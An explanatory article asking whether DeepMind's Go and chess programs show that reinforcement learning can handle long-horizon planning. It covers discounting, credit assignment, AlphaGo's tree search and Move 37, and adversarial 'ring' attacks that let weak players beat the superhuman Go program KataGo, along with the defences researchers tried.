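# Do DeepMind's game-playing systems show that reinforcement learning can handle long multi-step planning?

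## What the question means: delayed rewards, horizons and planning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Since 2013 the AI laboratory DeepMind, now part of Google, has used it to build programs that play Atari video games, Go, chess, StarCraft II and Stratego. In these games a move may bring reward only hundreds or thousands of steps later, so people cite the programs' wins when they debate whether RL can train systems to pursue distant goals in general.

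In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it played a stone, now known as Move 37, that commentators first took for a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's Hassabis (2026) wrote that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, and called the move "a display of incredible foresight". Sceptics answer that games, unlike most real problems, offer a perfect simulator, a clear winner and as many replays as the computers can run. They credit the wins to search, human data, intermediate rewards or the amount of practice, and doubt that any of this shows general long-range planning.

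Doubts about these results came soon after the wins. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called games "a very, very unusual thing", and Chelsea Finn, then a robotics researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that all these results came from settings that researchers could simulate perfectly. The article also listed StarCraft II as beyond AI's reach, which stopped being true within two years. Finn's point still holds for StarCraft II, which is itself a simulator.

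### How a system learns from reward

In RL, a system, usually called an agent, repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. In chess the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, which is an outcome-only reward. A designer can also give rewards during the game, say for capturing a piece, and these are called shaped rewards. Shaped rewards speed up learning, but a program that earns points for captures may learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game.

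The policy is the rule that picks each action, and here it is a neural network. The goal of training is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards. Most systems also learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from a given situation. In a game with a single reward at the end, the value of a position is in effect a forecast of who will win. Strong human players make the same forecast when they resign long before the last move.

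There are two basic ways to learn such a forecast. One is to play to the end and nudge the estimate for every position in the game toward the final result. The other, bootstrapping or TD learning, nudges each estimate toward the one that follows it:

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

Here α is a small number that sets how fast the program learns, and γ is the discount factor, explained below. Suppose the program rates a position at 0.5 and the next one at 0.6. It raises the first rating a little toward 0.6 without waiting to see who wins. Over many games, the effect of a win spreads back to the ratings of the positions that led to it.

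Final results are correct on average but noisy, because everything that happened after a move affects them, including luck and later blunders. Bootstrapped estimates fluctuate less, but any error in the next estimate carries over into them. Bootstrapping also has a practical advantage in some environments, where episodes are so long that waiting for the end takes too much memory and computation (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Many systems compromise by waiting a fixed number of steps before using the next estimate.

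DeepMind's board-game programs also rely on self-play, in which the program trains against copies of itself. The idea goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM in the 1950s. Because the opponent is always about equally strong, a small improvement shows up in the results. In a game without draws, self-play also produces a winner in every match, even when both sides play at random, so a reward based only on the outcome carries some information from the start of training.

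### Discounting

Most RL systems do not weigh all future rewards equally. They multiply a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Discounting future rewards keeps their sum finite even if the task never ends, which is the main mathematical reason for using it. Discounting isn't necessary in a game that always ends.

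Small changes in γ matter a great deal over long delays. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 1,000 steps from now counts for 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004, so nearer rewards will easily outweigh it. At γ = 0.999 it counts for about 0.37, and without discounting it keeps its full value. A common rule of thumb puts the discount horizon, the number of steps over which rewards still count for much, at 1/(1−γ).

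| γ | Discount horizon (steps) | Worth of a reward 100 steps away | Worth of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 | 1 |

Setting γ very close to 1 is the obvious remedy, and it works up to a point. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), researchers trained a standard model-free agent (one that learns without looking ahead through a simulator) on the dungeon game NetHack for 8 billion steps at several discount factors. Returns rose steadily as γ increased to 0.9995, then collapsed at higher values. The researchers suspect the cause is noise, since estimates that include more of the future vary more from one game to the next.

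Setting γ low changes the system's objective, because a quick success becomes worth more than a slow one. *ProCredit* (2026) measured this on models that work through a task over many turns. Among successful attempts at the same task, all with the same final reward, the shortest received the highest average credit in 92 to 94% of groups at γ = 0.95. Recomputing the credit without discounting lowered the figure to between 5 and 16%. Models trained with discounting took fewer turns, and they lost accuracy mostly on the medium and hard tasks, where the extra turns helped.

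So γ is hard to choose when a reward is both far off and rare. A low γ shrinks the reward to almost nothing. According to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), a high γ causes bias to accumulate in the value estimates, at least for methods that learn from data another policy produced.

### Three meanings of "long"

People call a task long for different reasons, and the reasons come apart.

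In the simplest sense, a long task is one that takes many time-steps. The number of steps depends partly on how often the designer has the agent act. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) calculates an engine controller's horizon in steps by dividing the fixed stretch of physical time the agent must take into account by the interval between actions. Halving the interval doubles the horizon, although the engine behaves just as before. Learning does get harder, because credit must be assigned among twice as many actions. But a large step count on its own is weak evidence that a task needs foresight.

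A task can also be long because the reward comes late. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a pure form of this, in which one early action largely determines the result and the learner has to ignore the irrelevant decisions between that action and the reward. Psychologists studied this in animals as delayed reinforcement. Late rewards are not necessarily rare, since an action might bring a reward every time, but a thousand steps later.

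A task can also be long in the sense that it has many dependent sub-goals, each useless without the next. In the standard toy example, the key-to-door task, an agent must pick up a key, carry it to a door and open the door to get a reward. Picking up the key earns nothing if the agent never goes to the door. Adding a chest that holds the key, and a lever that opens the chest, makes the task longer in this sense, even if the whole task takes only fifty steps.

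Go shows why it helps to distinguish the length of the horizon from the delay before a reward. Under the scoring rules computers use, a game lasts about 250 to 300 moves, far fewer than the thousands in a video game. But the rules don't reward good moves when a player makes them, so the delay is as long as the game.

### Credit assignment, exploration and compounding error

Long tasks cause trouble in more than one way, and a technique that cures one trouble may leave the others alone.

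Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo for himself, gave a simple example of how hard this can be. Two equally good programs play 100 games of 300 moves each. They play identically except in one game, where one program happens to play a better move and wins, making the score 51 to 49. If training then reinforces every move the winners made, only one move in 30,000 provides a useful signal and the rest are noise. Jang thinks this can still work with millions of games and a good baseline, which is an estimate of the average result from each position. Training subtracts the baseline so that only better-than-expected moves gain credit.

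Many methods use a cruder rule that gives more credit to actions closer in time to the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues explain why this works poorly early in training. If an agent in the key-to-door task picks up the key, wanders for hundreds of steps and then goes through the door by chance, the wandering gets more credit than picking up the key because it happened closer to the reward.

Exploration is the problem of finding the reward. Better credit assignment cannot help an agent that has never reached it. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest a rough test for telling the two problems apart: if the training data already includes successful attempts and the agent still does not improve, the problem is credit assignment. They say it is an open question how many successes a method needs before it starts to learn. In practice, researchers often judge this by eye.

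Compounding error comes from bootstrapping. Each estimate copies the mistakes of the next one, and the mistakes add up over a long chain. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, isolated this effect with a toy problem they call the combination lock, a row of states with two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. An agent acting at random would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of opening a 256-state lock without a mistake, so the difficulty of exploration alone would normally make it fail. Park and colleagues removed that obstacle by supplying data that covered every state evenly, and they also turned off discounting.

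They then compared two versions of DQN, the algorithm DeepMind had developed for Atari, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. One version bootstrapped after every step and the other after 64 steps, which cuts its chain of copied estimates in the longest lock from 4,096 links to 64. The one-step version got worse faster as the lock grew. Its estimates agreed with their neighbours about as well as the other version's, but they were much further from the true values, and the error increased with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all.

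More data was not enough to fix the standard methods either. Park and colleagues trained four common algorithms on four simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. All four failed completely at the hardest task, moving eight cubes. Shortening the chain helped on many of the tasks. So did splitting the policy in two, with one part choosing a nearby sub-goal and the other carrying it out, because it can be hard to learn how to act directly toward a distant goal even when the values are perfect. But these experiments used fixed datasets. An agent that keeps playing can correct some of its errors by acting on them and seeing what happens, and DeepMind's game programs mostly learned that way.

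### Two senses of planning

In the narrow sense, planning means explicit look-ahead, in which the program uses a model of the game to work through possible continuations before it moves, usually by tree search. In the loose sense, people say a program plans when its behaviour serves a distant goal, however it chooses its moves.

A program can plan in the loose sense without planning in the narrow one. A simple RL program that learns tic-tac-toe against a careless opponent will come to set traps several moves deep, without modelling the opponent or examining any possible continuations. It learns which positions tend to end in wins and moves toward them. Similarly, but on a much larger scale, Jang thinks a small network trained to predict the moves of expert Go players will beat most human players without any search.

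When a stone turns out useful a hundred moves later, the program may have read far ahead, or it may have learned from many games that such stones tend to help. Or human players may have learned this first and passed it on through their recorded games. Participants in the discussion of *Blake Richards on Why He is Skeptical of Existential Risk*, an interview with a neuroscientist who works on AI, asked more generally whether human-generated data might already contain enough long-term credit assignment that a machine need not do its own.

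How much a given win shows about long horizons depends on the answers to a few questions:

- Where did the reward come from? A single result at the end of the game is a much harder signal to learn from than a score that ticks upward every few seconds.
- What shortened the delay between action and reward? Candidates include tree search, a value function, human games to imitate, and a designer's decision to let the program act less often.
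- How much practice did the system need? AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Practice on that scale can average away a great deal of noise, and it is only available where a failed attempt costs almost nothing.
- What did the researchers test beyond winning? A system can do well at a long game for reasons unrelated to the horizon. The new method in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* has a controller that chooses among short-term behaviours, a design people often justify by appeal to long-term reasoning. It beat the other methods on NetHack, yet changing the controller's discount factor made little difference to its results. The researchers found this out only because they varied the discount factor and measured what happened.

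## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: search guided by a learned estimate of who is winning

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so no program can search the game to its end. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, used two neural networks to reduce the search. The policy network narrows the search to plausible moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind trained the two networks and combined them in a tree search.

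### Three stages of training

The team first trained the policy network to predict players' next moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. The team also trained a much cruder policy that was right only 24% of the time but needed 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.

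The second stage was RL. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and was rewarded only for the game's outcome, with no discounting. Training made all the winner's moves a little more likely and the loser's a little less likely. This is the crude credit assignment Jang described, which punishes a good move in a lost game along with the bad ones. Even so, after about 1.3 million games, played in a single day, the new policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Without any search, it also won 85% against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 games before each move. An earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi.

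In the third stage the team trained the value network to predict a game's winner from a single position. It generated 30 million self-play games, took one position from each, and labelled it with the final winner. The team had first trained the network on complete human games, but it memorised them because hundreds of nearly identical positions in each game share one result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

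### How the search picks a move

AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Start at the current position and walk down the tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each point.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new position if simulations have come this way often enough, and have the policy network assign a probability to each legal move there.
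3. Evaluate the position at the edge. AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a "rollout", a quick game that the crude policy plays from there to the end.
4. Pass the evaluation back up the path and update the average for every move along it.

The score in the first step is

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- s is the position and a is the candidate move.
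- Q(s, a) is the average evaluation from all simulations that went through move a, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).
- P(s, a) is the probability that the policy network gave the move, known as its prior.
- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and Σ_b N(s, b) is the total over all moves from that position.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has neglected. AlphaGo used 5 in its match against Fan Hui, the European champion.

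Suppose a position has three candidate moves and 100 simulations have passed through it, so the square root is 10.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80 | 0.10 | 5 × 0.50 × 10 / 81 = 0.31 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.10 | 15 | 0.20 | 5 × 0.10 × 10 / 16 = 0.31 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.01 | 5 | 0.40 | 5 × 0.01 × 10 / 6 = 0.08 | 0.48 |

The next simulation goes to B. Each visit shrinks B's bonus, and if its average stays at 0.20, C overtakes it after two more simulations. So a move to which the policy network gives a very low probability can still receive many visits, provided that it gets a first few and the evaluations are high. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which is less sensitive to a few lucky evaluations than choosing the move with the highest average.

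The team found that the imitation network supplied better priors than the stronger RL policy. They guessed that this was because human players spread their choices over several promising moves, while RL settles on one. However, games played by the RL policy gave better training data for the value network.

### Turning a distant result into an estimate for now

A program at move 60 of a 250-move game cannot search the remaining 190 moves, but it can search a few lines to around move 80 and use the value network to estimate how games from those positions tend to turn out. The result at move 250 affects the choice at move 60 through that estimate. The program only has to find a path to a position with a high estimate.

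The hard part of the credit assignment therefore happens in training, over millions of finished games, and the search covers a much shorter stretch of moves. The value network also learned directly from final results, without bootstrapping, so it avoided the accumulated copied errors that Park and colleagues measured. Final results are noisy, but thirty million games were enough to average out most of the noise.

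In 2016, though, AlphaGo still estimated who was winning with both the value network and rollouts, which played to the end of the game. Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo one at a time and rated each version on the Elo scale, where a 230-point gap means the stronger side should win about 79% of games. Each version ran on one machine with five seconds per move.

| Version of AlphaGo (2016) | Elo rating |
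|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with policy and value networks, no rollouts | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts, no value network | 2,416 |
| Search with all three | 2,890 |

The version that used only rollouts, which play the game out crudely to the end, beat the version that used only the value network in about 60% of their games. But the value-network version was still stronger than the best commercial program, Crazy Stone, which was rated 1,929. A single estimate from the value network was also nearly as accurate as rollouts by the strong RL policy, with about 15,000 times less computation.

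### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and used no rollouts. A single network, starting from random weights, produced both the move probabilities p and the value v.

The training loop is simple to describe. The program plays a game against itself and runs a search of 1,600 simulations before each move. The share of visits that each move received becomes a target, written π. When the game ends, every position in it also receives the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then reduces the loss

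l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate toward the final result, and the second pulls the move probabilities toward the search's choices. The third penalizes large weights θ. Here c is a different, small constant.

Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search visits them 400, 1,000 and 200 times. The targets are then 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, so the network learns to prefer the second move. This update does not depend on who won the game. The 2016 method learned about each move only from the game's result, which perhaps 200 other moves had also influenced. The search removes much of that difficulty by comparing the alternatives at each position, which gives the network a separate training target for each move.

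The game's final result is the only source of information about what a good position is. More accurate values improve the search, the network learns to copy the improved search, and the next search starts from a stronger network. Conclusions that once took 1,600 simulations become the network's first guess, and later simulations can build on them.

Three hours into one three-day training run, the program was greedily capturing stones, much like a beginner. After 19 hours it was playing for influence and territory, which bring benefits later. It was slow to learn ladders, which are among the first things human players learn. A ladder is a forced chase that can run diagonally across the whole board, and its result depends on a stone far from where it starts. The 2016 program had received the outcome of ladders as an input.

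*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied nearly the same method, under the name AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The value became an expected result, so that draws could count as 0, and AlphaZero dropped the tricks that relied on Go's symmetry. It used the same settings for all three games, apart from scaling the random noise that encourages exploration, with a separate network trained for each. Until then, chess and shogi programs had relied on evaluation rules that experts tuned by hand. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong.

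### The matches and their conditions

| Match | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo v. Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5–0 | One hour each, then three 30-second periods |
| AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | Two hours each, then three 60-second periods |
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days of training) v. the version that beat Lee | 100–0 | Same time limits as in Lee's match |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) v. AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | Two hours each |
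| AlphaZero v. Stockfish (chess) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | One minute per move |
| AlphaZero v. Elmo (shogi) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | One minute per move |
| AlphaZero v. AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60–40 | One minute per move |

Fan Hui, a professional ranked 2 dan out of 9, also played five informal games against AlphaGo with only the 30-second periods, and won two. He had chosen the time limits. AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan, and on 48 of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs) against Lee. Lee faced the same version in all five games, according to a participant in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* who cited an interview with a developer.

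AlphaGo Zero used only 4 TPUs when it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, is a more informative opponent because it used the same kind of network and the same training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the handmade inputs and rollouts. Human data was evidently not the source of AlphaGo Zero's strength, but the new network design accounts for a good part of it. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same games, the more modern layers added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

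The Stockfish result needs the most careful reading, because a different set-up might have changed the margin. Silver and colleagues ran Stockfish, then a world-champion program, on 64 threads with 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. They also gave it a fixed minute per move, so it could not save time for critical moments. Still, AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, and it gained more from extra thinking time.

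### Strength with and without search

After the 40-day run, Silver and colleagues entered two versions of AlphaGo Zero in a tournament. One used search, and the other played the network's most probable move without searching. The programs that searched had five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
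| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, but the formula is unreliable for gaps this large, so the estimate means little more than "almost never". The gap supports the view that AlphaGo's success came from search.

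The other half of the comparison points the opposite way. The network alone came within 100 points of the version that beat Fan Hui, which ran a full search on 176 graphics chips. It also sits above the 2,908 that Fan himself had held. A network that looks at the board once and moves, with no examination of continuations at all, was playing at about the level of a professional. It had to have learned a great deal about which positions pay off later. (The same comparison for chess comes up with MuZero below.)

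The rating of 3,055 does not show what RL achieves without search, though. The network played the tournament without search, but all 29 million of its training games used search to choose moves and to supply the network's targets. Testing RL alone requires removing search from both training and play, as the later Go program QZero did.

### Move 37

The best-known evidence for long-range planning in these programs is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would not normally consider playing one. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank who was commentating, wrote in the American Go E-Journal that the move surprised him. In Sequoia Capital's interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, Antonoglou, an engineer from the AlphaGo team, recalled that the team first thought the program had made an error.

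Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives Move 37 a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, which corresponds to the prior the program had learned from human games. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the move's average evaluation, Q, must have been very high to outweigh such a low prior. The selection formula supports this. With the constant from the Fan Hui match, a move with that prior has a bonus of only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations, worth about 2.5 percentage points of winning probability. The bonus might have led the search to try the move, but only good evaluations could have kept the search returning to it.

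The third is AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances. After the game, Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident from about the midpoint, when commentators could not tell who was ahead, as the American Go E-Journal reported in *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). But according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a draft essay by a computer scientist, expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches after Move 37, while AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage in the closing phase. The essay asks who other than AlphaGo could now settle the matter.

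These numbers are a good forecast but much weaker evidence of a plan. Q is an average over many simulated continuations, so a high value means that positions after the move tended to look favourable, not that the stone would matter in a particular fight a hundred moves later. To show that, someone would have to find the later fight in the continuations that the search favoured at move 37. Hassabis's description of "incredible foresight" rests on where the stone turned out to be, and it is not surprising that some early stone ends up in a useful place in a game of 211 moves.

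The move also had uses that came much sooner. Anders Kierulf, a Go software developer, noted in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (2016) that it made sense of two odd earlier moves, 15 and 29, and helped AlphaGo secure about ten points of territory there. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Lee also felt he had to defend the north of the board. A strong player does not need to see a hundred moves ahead to value a stone that serves several purposes at once. Later analysis also supports the move. KataGo, a newer program, would have made one exchange first and then played the same move, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019).

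So AlphaGo probably did show foresight, in a loose sense. It had learned from self-play that stones like this one are associated with winning many moves later, and it gave that more weight than what it had learned from human games. This is long-range credit assignment from a single reward at the end of the game.

In game 4, two games after people praised AlphaGo for seeing a hundred moves ahead, the same method failed. Lee's 78th move also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google DeepMind. Antonoglou said in the interview that AlphaGo evaluated the move as a mistake and its own position as still winning, so it did not respond properly. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* reports that AlphaGo made a mistake on its next move, and Lee won. The low prior probability of Lee's move probably contributed, since the search runs few simulations on replies to which the policy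 network assigns a low probability.

Antonoglou said the team fixed such blind spots mainly with a bigger network and more self-play. Researchers later found other blind spots in superhuman Go programs, and weak players could exploit them.

### What the setting supplies

Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applies most directly to games with full information in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They also listed the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had received and that a different game would have to replace. Much of what made the long delay manageable comes from the setting:

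- **Exact rules and a perfect simulator.** The search can try thousands of continuations per move, and every imagined board is exactly the one that would arise. A simulator with small errors would mislead a search more the deeper it went.
- **Full information.** Both players see the whole board. The position and its recent history therefore contain everything needed to judge who is winning, and a value network has something definite to learn.
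- **A clear result at a limited distance.** A training game of Go ended when both players passed or after 722 moves, and a fixed scoring rule then named the winner, so the program never had to search for its reward as the key-to-door agent does.
- **Millions of games.** The 40-day run used 29 million. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 8,000 years to match it.

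## How superhuman Go programs were beaten by weak opponents

AlphaZero depends on its learned estimate of who is winning. If that estimate is badly wrong for some kind of position, a much weaker player might be able to steer the game there and win. DeepMind has not released its Go programs, so outside researchers tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by a refined version of AlphaZero's method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but lost to beginners.

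### How the attacker learned

Self-play produces a program that is good against players like itself. Wang and colleagues wanted one that was good only against KataGo, so they trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from the attacker's own moves. Like KataGo, the attacker used tree search, but on KataGo's turns its search took the reply from KataGo's own policy network. This treats KataGo as if it moved without searching, which is inaccurate but turned out to be good enough. The attacker could query KataGo's network but never had access to its weights.

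An attacker that starts from random weights loses every game to a strong opponent and learns little. The team therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever the attacker was winning often enough. After reaching the strongest version, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move (a visit is one simulation of the search).

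The first attacker trained this way won on a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but none once KataGo used 32 visits. The team then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which found a much more serious weakness. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

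| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These figures are for KataGo without the ban on passing, so the ban did not cause the weakness. Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than about 128 visits, KataGo is stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker used only 600 visits, and giving it more did not help.

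The attacker plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server the attacker ranked at about beginner level.

### The ring of stones

The empty points next to a group of connected stones in Go are called its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. The attacker's winning strategy is to get KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's stones, and then to surround that ring from the outside.

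An expert player on the team analysed one game in detail:

1. The attacker opened with poor moves, and KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90% before move 10.
2. At move 20 the attacker started a small group in one corner region that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo's stones closed around it and formed the ring.
3. From move 74 the attacker began to surround the ring, which took more than 100 moves. KataGo mostly played elsewhere.
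4. At move 189 the attacker made the capture unavoidable. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone who had played for a few months might find.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the error arises because the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring the information would keep going around, so the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Nobody has confirmed this, but the ring does seem to be what matters. In a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) set up a small position that contained a ring and that Black was winning. A strong Go program they had trained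 put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered the figure to 1.7%.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games, then played without computer help against a customised KataGo, the strongest program available on the server at the time, and won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another open program, at 100,000 visits per move.

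### Why search did not help

KataGo missed captures that were only a few moves away. In 25 games that the attacker won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came about six moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. Against KataGo at 10 million visits, the gap was about eight moves. By comparison, admirers of Move 37 credit AlphaGo with seeing a hundred moves ahead.

The likely reason is that the same network guides the search. If the network rates the ring as safe, it treats a move that protects the ring as a wasted turn and still scores lines in which the attacker closes in as wins for KataGo. The search is then unlikely to follow those lines as far as the capture, which would reveal the mistake.

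More search helped in some cases. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them. But the attacker had meanwhile learned to create threats that KataGo could detect only by looking further ahead. In five positions from games the attacker won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

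The team also built a position by hand that requires a long but simple plan. Black has several disconnected groups and can win by following one rule. If White plays between two of the groups, Black connects those two at once, and otherwise Black connects any other two. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the plan is hard for KataGo because a single mistake over many moves loses the game. The position is unlike anything in a real game, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary play, but it is a rare example of a Go program failing at a long plan that people find easy.

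### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. Within months the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two defences of their own. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

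| Defence | New attacker | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some self-play games start from ring positions (version of December 2023) | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more such positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
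| The same | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| A transformer network in place of a convolutional one | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. A rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from taking a stone back, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. This attack and the one trained separately against the nine-round program both weakened sharply with more search. The attack on the nine-round program won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

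The nine-round defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker and kept beating the earlier ones, but a new variation on the ring could still defeat it. Human players see these variations as nearly the same. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could defend against their attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring.

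Tseng and colleagues tested a popular explanation for the weakness, that it came from using convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. A commenter on the blog post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* had pointed out that all the programs known to be vulnerable used such networks. Transformers can relate distant points directly, so the team trained what they call the first professional-level Go program based on a transformer. It had the same weakness. Both this program and a convolutional program trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the ring attack as they became stronger in training.

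That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program trained only against copies of itself rarely encounters an attack on a ring, because the copies haven't learned to exploit one either. Tseng and colleagues suggest that other training methods, such as the one behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, might discover such strategies during training and remove the weakness. They also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, since defending against any single known attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

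Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that the KataGo project began releasing in May 2024, so it is unclear whether those networks have the same weakness.

### A failure to read ahead or a narrow blind spot?

The case for the harsher reading is strong, but limited. KataGo lost because it relied on a judgment about a shape when carefully reading a few moves ahead would have shown the danger. A single stone could reverse that judgment without changing much else on the board. KataGo's search did not independently check the judgment because it mostly explored moves the network favored.

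Still, KataGo does read ahead. Given enough visits, its search found the saving move in eight of the ten positions above, and search defeats several of the attacks outright. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, and the defended programs remained superhuman, or close to it in the transformer's case. Researchers still rely on KataGo's judgment of ordinary positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how tense a position is.

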